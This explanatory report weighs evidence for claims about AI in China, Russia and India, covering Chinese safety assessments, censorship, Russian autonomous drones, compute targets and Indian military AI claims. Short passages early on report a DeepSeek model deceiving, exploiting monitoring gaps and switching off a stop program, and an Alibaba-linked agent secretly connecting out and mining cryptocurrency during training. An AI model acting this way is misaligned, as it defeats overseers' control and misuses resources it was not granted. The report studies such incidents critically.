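DeepSeek has made the bigger change by commissioning Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. DeepSeek was still a paying client, though, and Concordia might want its business again. FLI made the same objection to outside testing of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models, where the developers also offer to pay the testers.

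In October AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covered a Chinese AI safety group's results for DeepSeek's latest model. The group found the model's safeguards better than its predecessors'. On long tasks, though, it could still obey instructions to deceive, exploit gaps in the monitoring and switch off a program meant to stop it. These may be early results from the same assessment, so the two publications can't be treated as independent confirmation. The results are still much more specific than anything DeepSeek could show in July.

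Disclosure of incidents is rarer and harder to find. FLI's reviewers credited Alibaba with properly handling an incident of "agentic behaviors without permission". The incident probably involved ROME, an experimental AI agent built by researchers linked to Alibaba. During training, it opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers described this in a technical paper about building the agent, where a reader looking for an incident report could easily miss it. American developers more often disclose such cases in system cards and risk reports, but they too choose which ones to include.

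Announcements of new safety teams deserve as much caution as announcements of new weapons. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that in October the research unit of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, created a team for alignment and preparedness and began recruiting 10 researchers. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reported a claim that this was the first such department at a leading Chinese developer. FLI had already credited Z.ai and Alibaba with dedicated safety teams in July, so whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a department.

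### No safety work, unpublished work and work in Chinese

A Chinese company may keep its safety work private or publish it only in Chinese, so English speakers who can't find any may wrongly conclude that none exists.

It is very hard for outsiders to show that a company does no safety work. The best evidence usually comes from people who deal with its staff. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that the main Chinese developers each have only 5–10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. The two run a Chinese AI safety community whose courses attract employees of these companies, but they also want donations for their own auditing project, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage. If their estimate is right, these companies do some safety work, but not much. Some kinds of safety work seem to be missing everywhere. FLI found that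 none of the nine developers, including the American ones, had run trials on their flagship models to measure how much the models help people do dangerous things.

Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has broken a promise to publish. Developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, including Z.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance was also patchy elsewhere. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a similar domestic pledge in December 2024, but DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed it the following year. These are failures to disclose or to commit, and they don't show what the companies do internally.

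Unpublished safety work certainly exists, because every public chatbot needs a security self-assessment before launch. Most of this work concerns forbidden content, so its existence doesn't show that the CAC holds many tests for deception or bioweapons. State-backed testers also withhold details. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Its tests have found serious risks in Chinese models, but most of the published results don't name the model, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Outsiders therefore often can't tell which popular models are unsafe.

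CAICT also publishes long Chinese-language reports on AI safety. Some reach English readers only because a volunteer or small organization translates them. One example is the report summarized in Ding's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Before concluding that a Chinese company has published nothing, it makes sense to search for its Chinese name and the word *anquan* (安全). The word means both "safety" and "security", so many results will be about ordinary cybersecurity.

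### Censorship and policing

Censorship of Chinese chatbots is well documented, because the government publishes its censorship requirements and anyone can test the chatbots. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (2026) cites research from July 2026 which found that political requirements are increasingly part of the technical standards for generative AI. With an open-weight model, testers can find out where the censorship happens. If the downloaded model answers a question about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre but the official app deletes the answer, the app has a separate filter. If both refuse, the developer probably trained the model to do so.

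There is much less evidence on how the state uses AI to censor what people write. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset that a researcher had found on an unsecured server. It contained 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to flag posts on sensitive subjects, from military movements to complaints about corrupt police. The leak shows that someone was building such a system, but not who was building it or whether any platform used it.

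Policing is well documented for one place and period, Xinjiang in the late 2010s. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police there used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combined data on residents and flagged people for investigation. The grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and avoiding neighbors. According to a leaked official bulletin from 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the detention camps. The platform therefore counts as "used in practice", and the evidence for this is far stronger than for any of the PLA's AI systems. It's less clear how much of the platform was AI, because Human Rights Watch found that parts of it followed simple rules, such as flagging a driver who wasn't the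 car's registered owner.

More recent claims about Chinese policing mostly rest on purchase notices and companies' advertising, which rarely show how officers use a system or how often it flags the wrong person. The CAC register covers services for the public, so it doesn't provide this information either. Many American police departments also disclose little about their use of face recognition, and the federal inventory doesn't cover them. But American defendants can sometimes challenge the technology in court, and journalists have used court and police records to document wrongful arrests. Chinese courts and newspapers reveal far less about police mistakes, so the lack of similar reports from Xinjiang or Shanghai is not evidence that the systems there make fewer errors.

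## Judging claims about AI in Russia

Many Russian records have disappeared since 2022, but drones recovered in Ukraine provide physical evidence about Russian military AI. Outsiders lack this kind of evidence for China's military. The evidence on Russian civilian AI is weaker and consists mostly of speeches, targets and companies' own accounts.

### Russian drones at different stages

The most detailed public study is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She drew on official documents and leaders' statements, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists on the Russian army. Some of the channels are closed groups, so readers can't check all of her sources.

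The table lists the main systems in this study and in Bondar's companion study of command software. For each system, it shows the highest of the six stages that the evidence supports.

| System | Claimed function | Stage | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U drone | Finds and attacks targets without an operator | Used in practice | Whether software chose the targets |
| Molniya drone | Steers itself into a target that an operator has marked | Used in practice | How often it hits |
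| Lancet drone | Refines its own final approach | Used in practice | How much of the steering is the operator's |
| Kronshtadt's swarm | Lets one operator direct up to ten small drones | Announced | No confirmed use |
| Glaz/Groza software | Turns drone footage into coordinates for artillery | Used in practice | How much of it is AI |
| Svod software | Gives units a shared picture of the battlefield | Announced | Whether field trials took place |

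Volunteers first built the Molniya drone in garages, and it later went into mass production with government money. Its operator locks onto a target, and a small computer then tracks that patch of contrast in the camera image and corrects the flight path, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The computer can't distinguish a tank from a tractor. Because a person picks the target, the Molniya isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense of one that selects and attacks targets without further human action. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 for the Lancet. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, while a Lancet costs around $50,000. Some of the most widely used AI in the Russian army is therefore very simple, though launch counts don't show how many drones hit a target.

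Part of the evidence for the Lancet drone is an interview in which an operator said that a feature called "Ira" takes over during the final approach. The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, sells civilian drones with software called IRRA, which detects faults in energy infrastructure, and Bondar infers that the two are the same. The similar names make this plausible, but only a comparison of the code could confirm it. ZALA has also credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had steered the Lancet all the way to the target.

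The drone company Kronshtadt has promoted its swarm since 2021. Ukrainian soldiers who spoke to CSIS reported no encounters with one, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The small drone in its swarm plans was also called Molniya, but it appears to have no connection with the volunteers' design. Someone searching online could easily confuse the two drones and conclude that Russia has a mass-produced swarm, though nobody has seen one.

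### Does the V2U choose its own targets?

The V2U is a small drone that carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive over 40–60 kilometers. CSIS concludes that, with the V2U, Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". It argues that recent V2Us have no parts that would let an operator control them, carry enough computing power to find targets, and have behaved in combat as if they were making their own choices.

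The best-documented premise is that some later V2U drones lacked communication parts. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained LTE modems, which connect to mobile-phone networks and could have carried an operator's commands. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Unless somebody removed the parts or a crash destroyed them, nobody could have steered these drones in flight. CSIS doesn't say how many drones were examined, so the version without a modem could be the new standard or a single batch.

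A drone without a radio link has not necessarily chosen its own target. Cruise missiles have long flown without an operator's control to coordinates someone entered before launch. The V2U could do the same, finding its way without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored images.

The V2U's computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module made for robots, on a Chinese circuit board. It is powerful enough to recognize vehicles in live video, but it would also suit a drone that used its camera only to navigate. The software is better evidence of the drone's purpose. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that finds objects in an image and labels them. A program trained to find vehicles would be of little use for navigation, so if the report is right, the drone probably does look for targets. CSIS also writes that the software works from contrast, shape and motion "rather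 than semantic classification". That is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which analyzes single images and assigns each object to a category it learned in training. The drone may run other software as well, or the description may be imprecise.

The drones' behavior is the weakest premise. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. The modem-free drones in the study came at least five months later, and V2Us recovered in June still had modems. The main example of independent choice therefore comes from a different version of the drone than the evidence that no operator was involved. An operator watching video over a mobile network could have ordered the same diversion. Witnesses on the ground also couldn't have known the planned route, although a recovered drone's memory might show it.

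Claims that V2Us fly as a swarm are more tentative. Groups of six or seven have flown in formation with distinctive markings on their wings. Bondar suggests that the drones use these markings to recognize one another, but says this can't be confirmed. Soldiers might also paint the wings to tell batches apart or to keep their own side from shooting at the drones.

"Likely" still seems a fair word for the later version. If an officer programs the search area before launch and the software picks a truck within it, the drone counts as an autonomous weapon even though a person limited its choices. But the study's introduction drops the "likely" and states that the war has revealed fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. A more careful summary would be that Russia has used V2Us in combat, that some later ones apparently had no link to an operator, and that these probably selected their own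 targets. There is no public record of how often they attacked the right target.

Ukrainian specialists may already have better evidence, because CSIS mentions that they analyzed software from recovered drones. The list of object categories, the rule that triggers an attack and a flight log from a drone without a modem would answer most of the question. Ukraine might reasonably keep these secret, since publishing them would show Russia how much Ukraine knows.

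### Whose chips are in the drones

Ukraine's military intelligence service runs a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. It had more than 5,350 entries in January 2026. CSIS selected 705 drone components that could support AI and sorted them by where their manufacturers are headquartered.

| Type of component | Number | Largest shares by manufacturer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
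| Processors | 465 | United States just under 57%, Switzerland over 20%, Netherlands about 8% |
| Memory and storage | 122 | United States about 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | United States about 38%, China about 16%, Japan just over 15%, Netherlands under 14% |

American companies made more than half of all 705 components, and Chinese companies less than 9%. These shares are based on each company's nationality, so they don't show which country supplied the parts to Russia. A chip from a Californian company may come from a factory in Taiwan and reach Russia through a trader in Hong Kong. According to the same study, China is the main route by which Western chips reach Russia. The study also counts only parts relevant to AI, so it leaves out the V2U's Chinese motors and batteries.

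The label "AI-relevant" is also broad. The study includes every processor that could in theory run AI, along with motion sensors that almost any drone needs to fly level. Many of the Swiss processors are probably cheap controllers from STMicroelectronics, a company based near Geneva whose chips are common in ordinary drones. The Nvidia modules are much stronger evidence. Ukrainian investigators have found them in a V2U, a Shahed-136 attack drone and a ZALA reconnaissance drone. CSIS acknowledges that such parts show only that the hardware for AI is present. The percentages also don't show how many drones carried each part, or how many Russia has in stock.

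### Command software, and the ministry's claims

Bondar's companion CSIS study, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, covers the software that connects drones, commanders and guns. Since the early 2000s the Russian military has tried to build a single automated system for all its forces. The study finds that the military has largely shifted its effort to smaller tools for particular tasks.

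Glaz/Groza is the most successful of these. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target, and the Glaz app works out its coordinates from the drone's position and camera angle. A tablet or laptop running Groza then calculates how the gun crew should aim. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact point and Groza corrects the aim. According to CSIS, the system has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes. Units received pilot versions in early 2024, and by August 2025 the software was in fairly wide use. But most of these steps need only geometry and firing tables, so Glaz/Groza is better evidence of digitalization than of AI.

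Svod, which the defense ministry announced in August 2025, has a less promising history. Its predecessor, the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, appeared in exercises in 2016 and went into production by 2018, but reports from the field described unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. CSIS can't tell whether Svod is a new design or a reworking of the old one. The ministry planned field trials for autumn 2025, but the plan alone doesn't show that they took place.

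The study also reports the Russian military's ratings of its own AI, on a scale from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in real operation). Software that interprets images and sound gets 6–9, and software that interprets text gets 1–3. The low rating for text matters because Russian commanders spend more than half of their planning time on documents. It may reflect conditions in the army more than the state of Russian language technology, since the military had no text AI certified for its secure networks. Language models have also improved quickly since the ratings came out.

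The summary of the command study makes a stronger claim than its main text. According to the summary, Russian developers "actively adapt" foreign models such as Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA for military use. In the main text, the evidence about these models comes largely from the civilian job market. The main text reports no public evidence of formal partnerships between big Russian technology companies and the defense ministry, and predicts that the military will "likely" use the same tools. The V2U reportedly uses freely available AI software, YOLOv5, for military purposes, but YOLOv5 is an image-recognition program, not a language model.

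The study also cites Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's drone forces, who said that drones carry out up to 80% of the army's fire missions. People still fly most of these drones by remote control, so the figure isn't the share of strikes that use AI, though it could easily be misquoted that way.

Earlier in the war, Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the American research organization CNA, warned more broadly in *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* that it was often hard to tell whether the defense ministry had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine at all. He added that the ministry often claimed abilities well beyond those it had. He worked mainly from Russian public statements and military writing, and public data had become scarcer since the invasion. Wreckage has since removed part of his doubt, because a Jetson Orin found in a crashed drone can be verified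 without relying on Russian statements. His caution still applies fully to Svod, which outsiders know mainly from the ministry, and to an August 2025 ministry video in which staff show the defense minister, Andrei Belousov, a database of drone strikes that also supplies training data for AI. CSIS calls the video most likely propaganda but still treats it as a glimpse of real work.

The physical evidence has a different bias, because nearly all of it reaches the public through Ukraine, which gains from publicizing American chips and the threat from Russian drones. But Ukraine's engineers also have a strong reason to be accurate, because soldiers need to know whether jamming will stop a V2U. The Ukrainians Bondar consulted sometimes played down Russian abilities, as with the Lancet and the Kronshtadt swarm.

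Russian military scholars also admitted in early 2025 that their army was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

### GigaChat, Yandex and foreign models

Russia's best-known chatbots come from Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, and Yandex, the country's largest search company, which develops YandexGPT and Alice AI. Both companies have published the weights of some models, so outsiders can test them as they can Chinese open-weight models. President Vladimir Putin saw assistants based on GigaChat and Alice AI at a 2025 exhibition, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. The exhibition is evidence that these products exist, but not of how many people rely on them.

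CSIS found that large Russian companies tend to use GigaChat or YandexGPT, while start-ups and research groups choose open-weight models such as Mistral, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek. More than a third of AI job advertisements mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a model looks up documents before it answers. CSIS concluded that by mid-2025 companies had moved to "full-scale deployment". Job advertisements are weak evidence for that, because a company may be hiring people to build a system it doesn't have yet.

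CSIS's drone study goes too far in saying that Russia builds on foreign models rather than developing large ones from scratch, since Sberbank and Yandex train their own models. The description fits smaller developers better. Their products can be hard to classify, because a model with a Russian name and good Russian may have been trained mostly abroad. Saiga, a family of Russian-language chatbots, consists largely of foreign open-weight models with extra training in Russian. Readers can test a claim that a model is "sovereign" by asking who trained the original weights as well as who owns the servers.

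Shortages of chips and skilled people limit what Russian developers can do themselves. Sanctions block direct sales of advanced chips, so Russia buys them through intermediaries, mostly in China and Hong Kong. CSIS also cites 2024 reports that Indian companies, including drug makers, had shipped servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other advanced parts to Russia. Bendett adds that many IT professionals left after the invasion. In December 2022, Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the industry, had gone abroad, but that about 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. His figures cover all IT workers, and losing a few dozen of the best AI researchers could matter more than losing thousands of web developers.

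The clearest evidence of AI use inside Russia comes from policing. In 2019 Moscow police arrested Nikolay Glukhin in the metro, days after he had ridden it with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used face recognition to identify and catch him, and ruled that this violated his rights. The judges partly had to infer that the police had used it, because Russian law did not require them to record such searches. The court can't hear complaints about anything Russia has done since 16 September 2022, so its rulings won't provide similar evidence about later events.

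### Putin's speech of 26 November 2026

Putin uses Sberbank's annual conference, AI Journey, to set out AI policy. This year he called for an updated national AI strategy and a plan to carry it out. Luan (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a Xinhua report that cites the Kremlin's website, lists four measures to support Russian models:

- digitizing large amounts of reliable data for training
- a page on every mobile operating system in Russia where users can choose an AI model, with Russian ones among the options
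- conditions that speed up adoption and make Russian models worth investing in
- wider use of AI in research and national technology projects

Putin also proposed public-private partnerships to build data centers, and rules barring AI agents from certain actions without human control. Based on the speech, all of this counts as "announced".

Putin's reasons are more informative. He warned of outsiders who "press a button, and everything stops working", and of models that quietly teach foreign values to millions of people, according to Kommersant's *Путин* (2026). In Kommersant's *Путин призвал расширить цифровизацию данных для обучения российских моделей ИИ* (2026), he calls training data a matter of "the sovereignty of our thinking". A foreign company can cut off an online service, but it can't switch off an open-weight model that a Russian company has already downloaded. The downloaded model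 would still reflect its developer's choices about training, so using one addresses only the first danger.

Putin once said that whoever monopolized AI would rule the world. He now says that even the newest models don't guarantee superiority and that people and autonomous systems have to work together, according to RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). This could be a real change of view, but it would also suit Russia's interests, since Russia doesn't have the newest models.

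One way to judge the speech is by what followed the previous one, in November 2025, when Putin called for a body to coordinate work on Russian generative AI. Bryanski (2025), in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, translated the body's name as "task force", while CSIS uses "National Headquarters", so a reader could mistake one proposal for two. In February 2026 Putin signed a decree creating a presidential commission on AI, whose members include the defense minister, the head of the FSB security service and representatives of companies such as Yandex. CSIS describes the commission as a result of the 2025 speech, although its summary lists the headquarters and the commission as separate bodies. In April Putin discussed AI with officials and technology companies at the Kremlin, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026).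 The 2025 speech therefore led to at least one new institution within about three months, but none of this is evidence of new computing power or wider use of AI.

### One exaflop by 2030

The strategy that Putin wants to update already has a target for compute. CSIS reports that Russia plans to raise its capacity from 0.073 exaflop to one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second, by 2030. How much computing power that represents depends on how many bits the computer uses for each number, because the same chip is much faster with shorter numbers. Training AI models usually takes 16 bits or fewer, while scientific simulations often need 64. CSIS doesn't say which kind of calculation the target refers to.

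The table converts the target into Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022. It uses Nvidia's theoretical maximum speeds for the fastest standard version.

| Type of calculation | Teraflops per chip | Chips needed for one exaflop |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | about 1,000 |
| 64-bit, using the chip's matrix units | 67 | about 15,000 |
| 64-bit, without them | 34 | about 29,000 |

Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed of 1,979 teraflops for calculations that can skip half the numbers. Using that speed would cut the first total to about 500 chips.

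The Russian government probably took its starting figure of 0.073 exaflop from the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The seven Russian machines on the November 2021 list had a combined speed of about 0.074 exaflop on the ranking's standard test, which uses 64-bit numbers. If the government measures progress in the same way, Russia needs nearly 14 times its earlier capacity, or about 14,000 more H100s even at their theoretical maximum speed. If officials instead add the 16-bit speed of new AI chips to the old 64-bit total, about 940 H100s would be enough.

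Whether the reported 2024 shipments from India could meet Russia's 2030 target depends on the numerical precision used to measure computing power. At roughly $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $300 million would buy about 8,600 H100s. Together they could reach about 8.5 exaflops at 16 bits, several times the target, but only 0.6 at 64 bits, which would leave Russia well short. An import record also doesn't show that anyone has installed the chips.

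The update could also change the target. Balakirev (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, quotes Putin describing the strategy as running to 2036, but the version in CSIS's study ends in 2030. A new figure for 2036 would be comparable with the old one only if both used the same number of bits. American figures need the same check, because AI companies often describe their data centers in 16-bit or even 8-bit terms, while Frontier, a US government supercomputer, passed one exaflop in 2022 on the 64-bit test.

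## Judging claims about AI in India

India publishes more about its AI in English than China or Russia does. But most of the material on its military AI comes from officers describing their own systems. The record on civilian AI is better, and includes budgets, ministries' answers to a parliamentary committee and models that anyone can download.

### Who runs defense AI

In 2018 a task force led by N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons, studied how India's armed forces could use AI. On its advice, the government created the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency the following year. The Defence Minister chairs the council and the senior civil servant for defense production chairs the agency, according to the Press Information Bureau's official statement *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022).

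| Body | Main role in AI |
|---|---|
| Defence AI Council | Gives guidance from the top |
| Defence AI Project Agency | Gets AI into the work of defense organizations |
| Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) | Develops technology, including at its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics |
| The Army's Directorate General of Information Systems | Develops and provides Army software |
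| Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff | Coordinates projects across the Army, Navy and Air Force |

The plan set aside ₹100 crore (₹1 billion, or roughly $12 million) a year for five years, according to ELP, an Indian law firm. India must spend more than this on military AI, because DRDO and the services have their own budgets. Those budgets are getting harder to study, because the government stopped publishing full details of each service's allocation in 2024 (Tarapore 2026, *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy*).

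Official counts of AI projects don't show how many systems troops have. In 2022 a junior minister told Parliament that state-owned arms makers had completed 40 of their 70 planned AI projects, according to Daily Excelsior's *Artificial Intelligence roadmap for all defence PSUs put in place*. "Completed" could mean a working prototype or equipment in soldiers' hands. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh launched 75 AI products the same year, and his website credits them to the armed services, DRDO, state-owned arms makers and private industry. But in 2026, CLAWS, a New Delhi think tank close to the Army, credited "over 75" products to two DRDO laboratories. Judging DRDO by that figure would probably give it credit for other organizations' work.

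### The Army's target for 2026–27

The Indian Army plans to bring AI into its operations, but published accounts disagree about how ambitious the plan is. *Army plans rollout of AI by 2026-27* (Dutta, 2025), which relies on unnamed sources, lists areas where the Army plans to deploy AI, from drone swarms and combat simulations to chatbots and tools that summarize long reports. The Tribune's *India AI Summit gives a glimpse of artificial intelligence systems* describes the goal as "full integration" by 2027. The Army could meet the first version with a few useful tools, but full integration would be much harder. India's 2026–27 financial year ends on 31 March 2027, so the deadline may be less than four months away, and neither account explains how to tell whether the Army has met it.

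The Indian Army displayed some of its systems at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Indian Army showcases dual use AI technologies at India AI Summit* (2026) lists 12 applications "in use". They include software that marks trainees' tests, a device that warns drowsy drivers, a face-recognition system called XFace and a map-based tool for UN missions. None is a weapon, and the Army didn't give user numbers or test results. The list shows that "in use" can cover very ordinary software, but it isn't a fair sample of the Army's military AI, because the Army chose systems with civilian uses for a civilian event.

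PRAKSHEPAN, one of the 12, would be fairly easy to evaluate. The Army says it predicts landslides, floods and avalanches three to seven days ahead. If the Army published dated forecasts, outsiders could compare them with what happened and count the false alarms.

Another, EKAM, offers chat, translation and document writing on a network cut off from the internet. An earlier government notice, iDEX's *AI as a Service along with Infra Setup*, asked companies to help build this kind of service for the Army. It doesn't name EKAM, so the connection is only an inference.

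The invented claim that "the army has an AI drone swarm" also has a real counterpart. *AI in Modern Warfare* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the Indian Army flew 75 drones in a simulated attack at a parade in 2021 and acquired its first offensive swarm in February 2023. If the Army took delivery, the swarm has reached the "issued to users" stage. Its reported range of at least 50 kilometers and reported ability to home in on moving vehicles still need test evidence.

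In October 2026, the Indian AI company Sarvam signed a memorandum of understanding with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff. Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) reports that the company will build AI for decision support, finding targets and combining sensor data, and that humans will oversee operational decisions. A memorandum usually isn't a purchase contract, so this work counts as "announced". The framework is broad and was signed close to the deadline, which suggests that much of the integration is still to come.

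### What the Army says AI did in Operation Sindoor

On 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir, India attacked nine sites in Pakistan that it linked to terrorist groups. The fighting, which India calls Operation Sindoor, lasted four days. In October, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni told reporters in New Delhi how the Army had used AI. He ran the Directorate General of Information Systems during the operation, so he knew the software well but was also judging his own directorate's work.

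The table draws on ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* and Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025).

| Sahni's claim | Stage it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| About 23 applications together gave a shared picture of the battlefield, intelligence and supplies | Used in practice | Logs, or accounts from the units that used them |
| AI helped assess threats and review the previous three hours of fighting | Used in practice | Which decisions it influenced |
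| A model using 26 years of data located guns and missile units with 94% accuracy | Used in practice | What "accuracy" means, and how anyone checked it |
| A weather application helped artillery fire precisely at long range | Used in practice | A comparison with ordinary forecasts |
| Humans stayed "in the loop" | Announced, as a policy | How often officers rejected a suggestion |
| A military language model would be working within six months | Announced | A release, then evidence of use |

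The four "used in practice" ratings depend on Sahni's testimony. He was a senior official, not one of the soldiers using the software, so his testimony is close to the weakest evidence that could justify those ratings.

The 94% figure doesn't by itself prove that the system works, because it could mean several things. Suppose Pakistan had 100 guns near the border and the software named 50 positions, 47 of which held a gun. The software would be right about 94% of the positions it named but would have missed 53 of the 100 guns. The 26 years of data are another problem, because in peacetime a model could score well by predicting that each unit is where it usually is. In a war, units move to avoid being hit, so a high score from quieter months might not hold.

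Press reports made the claim stronger. Sahni was talking about locating equipment, but The Tribune's headline, *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, turned this into a rate of hits. Artillery can miss a gun that the software has located correctly. Rediff reported "over 90 per cent" for tracking Pakistani sensors and the units they belong to, which may be the same result. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says* also gives "above 90%" and refers to "high-confidence strikes". ThePrint reported that the weather application forecast 48 hours ahead, while Rediff reported 72. All four reports rely on the same briefing, so they don't confirm one another.

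The six months Sahni allowed for the language model ended in April 2026. EKAM's chat feature, shown in February, might use the promised model, but the Army didn't identify the feature's model in its description.

### What outsiders can confirm

The independent evidence about India's strikes is good, but there is almost none about the AI. Tarapore, in the Hoover Institution's annual survey of India, judges that the Indian military released "clear and irrefutable evidence" that its first attacks were precise. India then struck at least 11 Pakistani air bases. But air bases don't move, and a modern cruise missile can hit one without AI. Much of this evidence also concerns air-launched weapons, while Sahni was describing the Army's software.

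In May 2025, an official account from the Press Information Bureau credited an Air Force network with coordinating air defenses in real time. A network can share radar tracks and assign targets with conventional software, so real-time coordination alone doesn't show that the network used AI.

Some of Tarapore's findings fit poorly with the Army's account. India lost aircraft on the first night, and later reporting suggested that the main cause was flawed intelligence about the range of Pakistan's air-to-air missiles. India's greatest losses came from artillery exchanges across the line dividing Kashmir, which probably killed dozens of civilians. Sahni said his system could find guns, among other things. Neither finding refutes him, because the Army may have located the guns and been unable or unwilling to destroy them in time. Date-stamped software outputs, checked against satellite images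 of the same positions, would be much better evidence than the strike videos.

Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, who heads India's nuclear forces, made a similar claim about China at the February summit. He said that predictive AI tools had helped the Army counter Chinese troops at Yangtse, on the disputed border, in December 2022. Joshi notes that people had previously assumed the Army got a warning from the United States, though it could have had both. Rana spoke more than three years after the event, and his claim would need at least a prediction dated before it as support.

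### Indian analysts who think the country lags

Joshi, a fellow at the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, writes that India is "clearly behind the US and China" in AI. He also complains that the three services have not integrated their data, so their models can't combine information from all three. The Air Force and Navy were barely visible at the summit, although he doubts they are inactive. CLAWS, despite being close to the Army, agrees that the services have no shared data platform, and adds that frontline units lack computing power and that India depends on foreign technology. The Sarvam agreement would give all three services access to the same models, but it wouldn't by itself get them to share data.

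These criticisms are more useful than the same writers' praise. Joshi wrote that Operation Sindoor offered "significant validation" of the Army's concepts and plans, and CLAWS used almost the same sentence three months later. Both articles rely on Sahni for their account of what the AI did, so the agreement between the two think tanks adds little evidence.

Joshi offers a "striking measure" of the gap by comparing how many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, each country has. He gives India about 38,000, against hundreds of thousands in China and millions in the United States. The Indian figure matches the number of GPUs available through one government program, the IndiaAI Mission. If that is its source, it leaves out chips that companies in India use privately, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap, though the gap is still very large.

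### The IndiaAI Mission

The best public account of the IndiaAI Mission is *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that reproduces ministries' written answers at length. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years.

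| Part of the mission | ₹ crore | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation center, which funds Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Training people in AI skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Developing applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Public datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| "Safe & Trusted AI" | 20.46 | 0.2% |

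The mission plans to spend very little on safety, equal to a fifth of its overheads. Other parts of government may also pay for safety work.

The mission's portal offers 38,231 GPUs, well above the original goal of 10,000. They rent for under ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, less than a third of the global price the ministry cites. In February 2026 the IT minister said the mission would add another 20,000 within weeks. More than 270 users had registered, but the GPU and user counts don't show how much the GPUs are used.

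The mission chose 12 companies and consortia from 506 proposals to build Indian models. It has also brought 30 applications to the prototype stage and selected five for national use, though these five may not have reached the public.

The committee's report is more reliable on budgets than on economic benefits. Members presented it in March 2026, but it still includes a forecast that AI would add as much as $500 billion to India's economy "by 2025".

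### Public services and policing

India has 22 officially recognized languages besides English, and translation is one of the government's main uses for AI. Its Bhashini program aims to translate speech between Indian languages and let people use government websites by voice. Parliament's committee describes the program's purpose but gives no figures for errors or regular users. A system that works well in Hindi may work poorly in Santali, so a careful claim would name the language and the service.

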